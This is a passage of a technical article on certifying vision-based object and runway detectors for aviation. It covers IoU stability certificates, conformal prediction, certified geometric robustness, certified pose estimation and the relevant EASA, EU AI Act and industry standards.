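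Knowing that a detector is stable is still useful. If sensor noise changed each pixel value by at most ε, the noise-free image lies within ε of the recorded one. A certificate for that distance therefore covers the noise-free image too, so the noise cannot have moved the box far.

Stability can also be combined with separate evidence about how accurate the original box is. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, as distances do, so for a true box G

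IoU(G, f(x)) ≥ IoU(G, f(x0)) + IoU(f(x0), f(x)) − 1.

If the original box has an IoU of 0.8 with the runway and every perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.8 with the original, then every perturbed box has an IoU of at least 0.6 with the runway. If the stability certificate guarantees an IoU of only 0.5 with the original box, the guaranteed IoU with the runway drops to 0.3. IoUCert also takes minutes per image, which is far too slow for use during a landing.

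### From 50 images to a population

Brückner and colleagues chose their 50 images at random, so the 42 successes can also be used to estimate the success rate across the collection the images came from. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate is 71% to 93%. Narrowing it to about two percentage points either way would take around 1,300 images. IoUCert averaged 191 seconds per image for a brightness limit of 0.1, and at that speed 1,300 images would take nearly three days of computing. A limit of 0.3 may well take longer.

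The interval applies only to images that the detector handles correctly without a perturbation. If those make up 90% of all images, the detector is both correct and provably robust on between 64% and 84% of all images.

The calculation also assumes independent images. Fifty frames from one landing approach show the same runway moments apart, so they contain much less information than one frame from each of 50 airports. However large the collection is, the calculation doesn't cover airports, cameras or seasons missing from it.

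### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about new images. It enlarges the detector's boxes by a fixed margin so that they contain the whole object at a chosen rate. A simple version works as follows:

1. Run the detector on labelled calibration images that played no part in its training. For each of the n objects, record how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
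2. Sort the n numbers and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate one is willing to accept.
3. Enlarge every box in new images by this margin.

With 99 calibration objects and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest number, say 7 pixels. If a new object comes from the same source as the calibration objects, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case a margin of 7 pixels is enough. The method suits full-size detectors because it requires no assumptions about the network and the only extra work on a new image is enlarging the boxes.

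Other versions calculate a separate margin for each edge. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives each edge a quarter of the permitted error, so an error rate of 10% for the box becomes 2.5% per edge. The paper also distinguishes the share of objects contained across all classes from the share within each class. If 90% of the objects are cars and the rest are bicycles, boxes that contain 94% of the cars but only 54% of the bicycles still contain 90% of the objects overall. Calibrating each class separately solves this problem, but at 2.5% per edge it requires at least 39 examples of every class.

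*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies conformal prediction to YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 runway detectors with α = 30%, which means the boxes should contain the runway in at least 70% of cases. Very large boxes would easily meet this target, so the paper introduces a score, conformal mAP, that requires both full containment and a sufficient IoU. A box that cuts off one row of the runway's pixels can have an excellent IoU and still fail the containment test. Two models, probably the original detectors without enlarged boxes, scored only 0.77% and 1.31% because very few of their boxes contained the whole runway.

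The second network of a landing system needs containment, but enlarging a box to achieve it can lower the IoU. Adding 5 pixels on every side of a perfect 20-by-20-pixel box lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.44.

Enlarging boxes does not help if the detector has missed the object altogether. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses this with a separate guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the detector outputs at least as many boxes as there are objects in an image. This guarantee does not depend on where the boxes are, so a box on the wrong thing also counts.

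A conformal guarantee and a robustness certificate cover different risks. Conformal prediction guarantees an average rate of correct answers on new images, provided those images resemble the calibration images. A detector calibrated on clear days has no guarantee in fog, or against an attacker who chooses images unlike the calibration set. Because the rate is an average, failures may also cluster in the hardest cases, such as distant runways. A worst-case robustness certificate has no such exceptions, but it covers only small changes to one known image.

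In principle, conformal prediction and verification can be combined. Suppose the conformal margin is 7 pixels, and a verifier proves for the recorded image that noise cannot have moved any edge of the predicted box by more than 3 pixels. Expanded by 10 pixels, the box then contains the object in 90% of cases despite the noise. This would require a verifier fast enough to run on every new image.

### How well perturbation sets match real conditions

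Aircraft bank and cameras shake, so a runway detector also has to cope with tilted and shifted images. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses Super-DeepG, a method developed by the VerifIoU team, to prove that classifiers withstand rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting of the image.

As an image rotates, the value of each pixel follows a curve that depends on the angle. Super-DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines, which CROWN can then carry through the network. For the lower line, it samples a few angles and fits a line that stays below the curve at all of them. The curve could still dip below the line between two samples. To rule this out, the method computes a limit L on how fast the gap between curve and line can change per degree. It divides the range of angles, of width w, into N equal pieces and measures the gap r(θi) at the middle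 of each. The gap can't be smaller anywhere than

min over i of r(θi) − L · w / (2N).

If this number is negative, lowering the line by the same amount makes it valid for every angle in the range. With pixel values from 0 to 1, L = 2 per degree, w = 1° and N = 250, the subtracted term is 0.004, or about one grey level. Super-DeepG therefore needs no unproved assumption about the angles between samples, unlike COMMIT, but it works only for changes that follow a known formula.

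Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG on 100 images from each dataset. For handwritten digits and rotations of up to 30° either way, it certified 98%, every image the network classified correctly without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per image. An older method, DeepG, took 211 seconds for the same result, although it ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card. For small photographs of ten kinds of object and rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65%, while the network classified 74% correctly without rotation. For TinyImageNet, a more varied collection, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, using a network not trained for rotations. All these networks are classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues name object detection as the next step.

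Even a perfect proof about rotated images is not a proof about photographs from a banking aircraft. Cohen and colleagues use a formula that sets every point outside the original image to 0, so a rotated image has black corners where a real camera would record more of the landscape. At 30°, these corners make up about 15% of a square image. They are harmless in images of digits on a black background but could matter in images of an airport.

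Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, start from things that actually happen at airports. They pasted pictures of people and vehicles into photographs of a parked airplane. Their perturbation set consists of all blends of the original image x0 with one to four altered versions:

x = ω0x0 + … + ωnxn, where no ωi is negative and they add up to 1.

This set contains each altered image, but the images between them are unrealistic. The image halfway between one with a person on the left and one with a person on the right shows two half-transparent people. The set does not include an image with one solid person in the middle, so the certificate does not cover someone walking across the scene.

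Weather is even harder to describe. Fog, for example, fades distant objects more than near ones, so simulating it realistically requires the distance to every point in the image. A proof would cover only the simulated fog, and someone would have to check the fog model against real photographs.

### From boxes to positions

A vehicle must locate the objects around it, and a box in an image is only one step towards that. Luo and Liu verified a later step, a network that marks 23 keypoints on the parked airplane, from which a separate calculation estimates the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The table gives their results for 200 photographs, with one altered image per set and the pasted object next to the airplane.

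| Permitted error in angle | Permitted error in position | Accurate enough on the original image | Certified, keypoints together | Certified, keypoints separately | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4, 4 and 20 m | 200 | 199 | 95 | 200 |
| 5° | 2, 2 and 10 m | 198 | 196 | 0 | 198 |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 190 | 136 | 0 | 190 |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 97 | 10 | 0 | 86 |

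Checking the keypoints together helps because their errors can cancel. Suppose the position estimate is good enough as long as two keypoint errors add up to between −4 and 4 pixels. Errors of 3 and −1 are then acceptable, but a method that checks each keypoint separately rejects them because it has to limit each error to 2 pixels in either direction. With 46 coordinates, the separate limits become much tighter.

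Luo and Liu report a certified rate of 10.3% for an error of 1°, counting only the 97 photographs on which the network was already accurate enough. Counting all 200 photographs, the rate is 5%. The rates also fall when the pasted objects cover part of the airplane. With four altered images per set, Luo and Liu certified 65 of 126 photographs at the widest tolerance. They also use a linear approximation to derive the keypoint limits from the permitted position errors, so proving that the keypoints stay within their limits does not strictly prove that the position error stays within its own.

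*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) presents a method that needs neither a trained detector nor a ground-truth label. The method starts from a target of known shape, such as a runway marking or a road sign. Before the journey, it divides all possible camera poses (positions and orientations) into small groups and computes which pixels the target could occupy for each group. When an image arrives, it discards the groups that are inconsistent with it and narrows down the rest. The resulting set of poses must contain the true one, so the method guarantees correctness for a new image, which a stability certificate cannot do.

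The set contained the true pose for all 100 simulated landing images and all 138 real images of a road sign. The calculation took two to three seconds per image on average. For the real images, after basic noise removal, the set filled an average of 1.17% of the space of possible poses. This is less precise than it sounds because a pose has six dimensions, and a box that spans 48% of the range in each dimension also fills only 1.2% of the volume.

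The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible, that the camera records all of its edges, and, in the road-sign test, that noise alters at most 1% of the pixels. Ladner and colleagues used an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness and detects edges reliably. They based the 1% limit on measurements, and they acknowledge that bad weather can hide the target.

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) connect a certified object detector to a certified pose estimator so that the guarantee also holds in cluttered scenes. This kind of link was missing between the two runway networks. However, they design and train their networks around a geometric model of the target, so the method does not certify an existing YOLO model.

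Proving that a detector reports the correct position does not prove that the vehicle will behave safely, because the vehicle also needs a controller that reacts correctly and in time. Even a correct box is useless if it arrives too late. Conversely, a detector that misses the runway in one frame may do no harm if it finds the runway in the next.

### What rules and standards ask for

No current EU rule or aviation standard appears to require a formal proof about an object detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest, because in its guidance it accepts formal methods as possible evidence and expects them to be useful for one specific task.

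Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples as a threat to address but does not prescribe how to demonstrate robustness. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. For aircraft, it takes effect through aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that includes Article 15. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

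EASA's more detailed guidance is in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. Three of its objectives for companies seeking approval are relevant here:

- **Stability (LM-12).** The company should verify that the model remains stable under expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, throughout the conditions in which it will operate. Certificates for 50 images cover only 50 small parts of those conditions.
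- **Robustness (LM-13).** The company should test the model in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and with adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".
- **Conversion (IMP-06).** The company should show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer has not damaged its properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods and gives formal methods as an example. Quantisation is one such conversion.

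In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already applied formal methods to a network for ground maintenance that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They found the methods useful for checking stability and robustness, but concluded that the tools needed further development for models with many inputs, which include camera-based detectors.

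In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) still described Issue 3 as proposed in a summary for aviation authorities that September. The summary lists robustness testing among the evidence for AI assurance and does not mention formal proofs.

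Aviation also lacks a finished industry standard for machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards, such as DO-178 for aviation software, are insufficient because developers of AI systems work from data instead of detailed requirements. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing a new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report from June 2026 (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development, so it cannot yet require anyone to provide a proof.

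The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI from December 2024. It is voluntary, so it does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to prove anything about a detector. ISO/IEC 42119-3, a broader draft on verifying AI systems, covers formal methods more explicitly. It describes theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis as ways to demonstrate robustness, especially in safety-critical applications.
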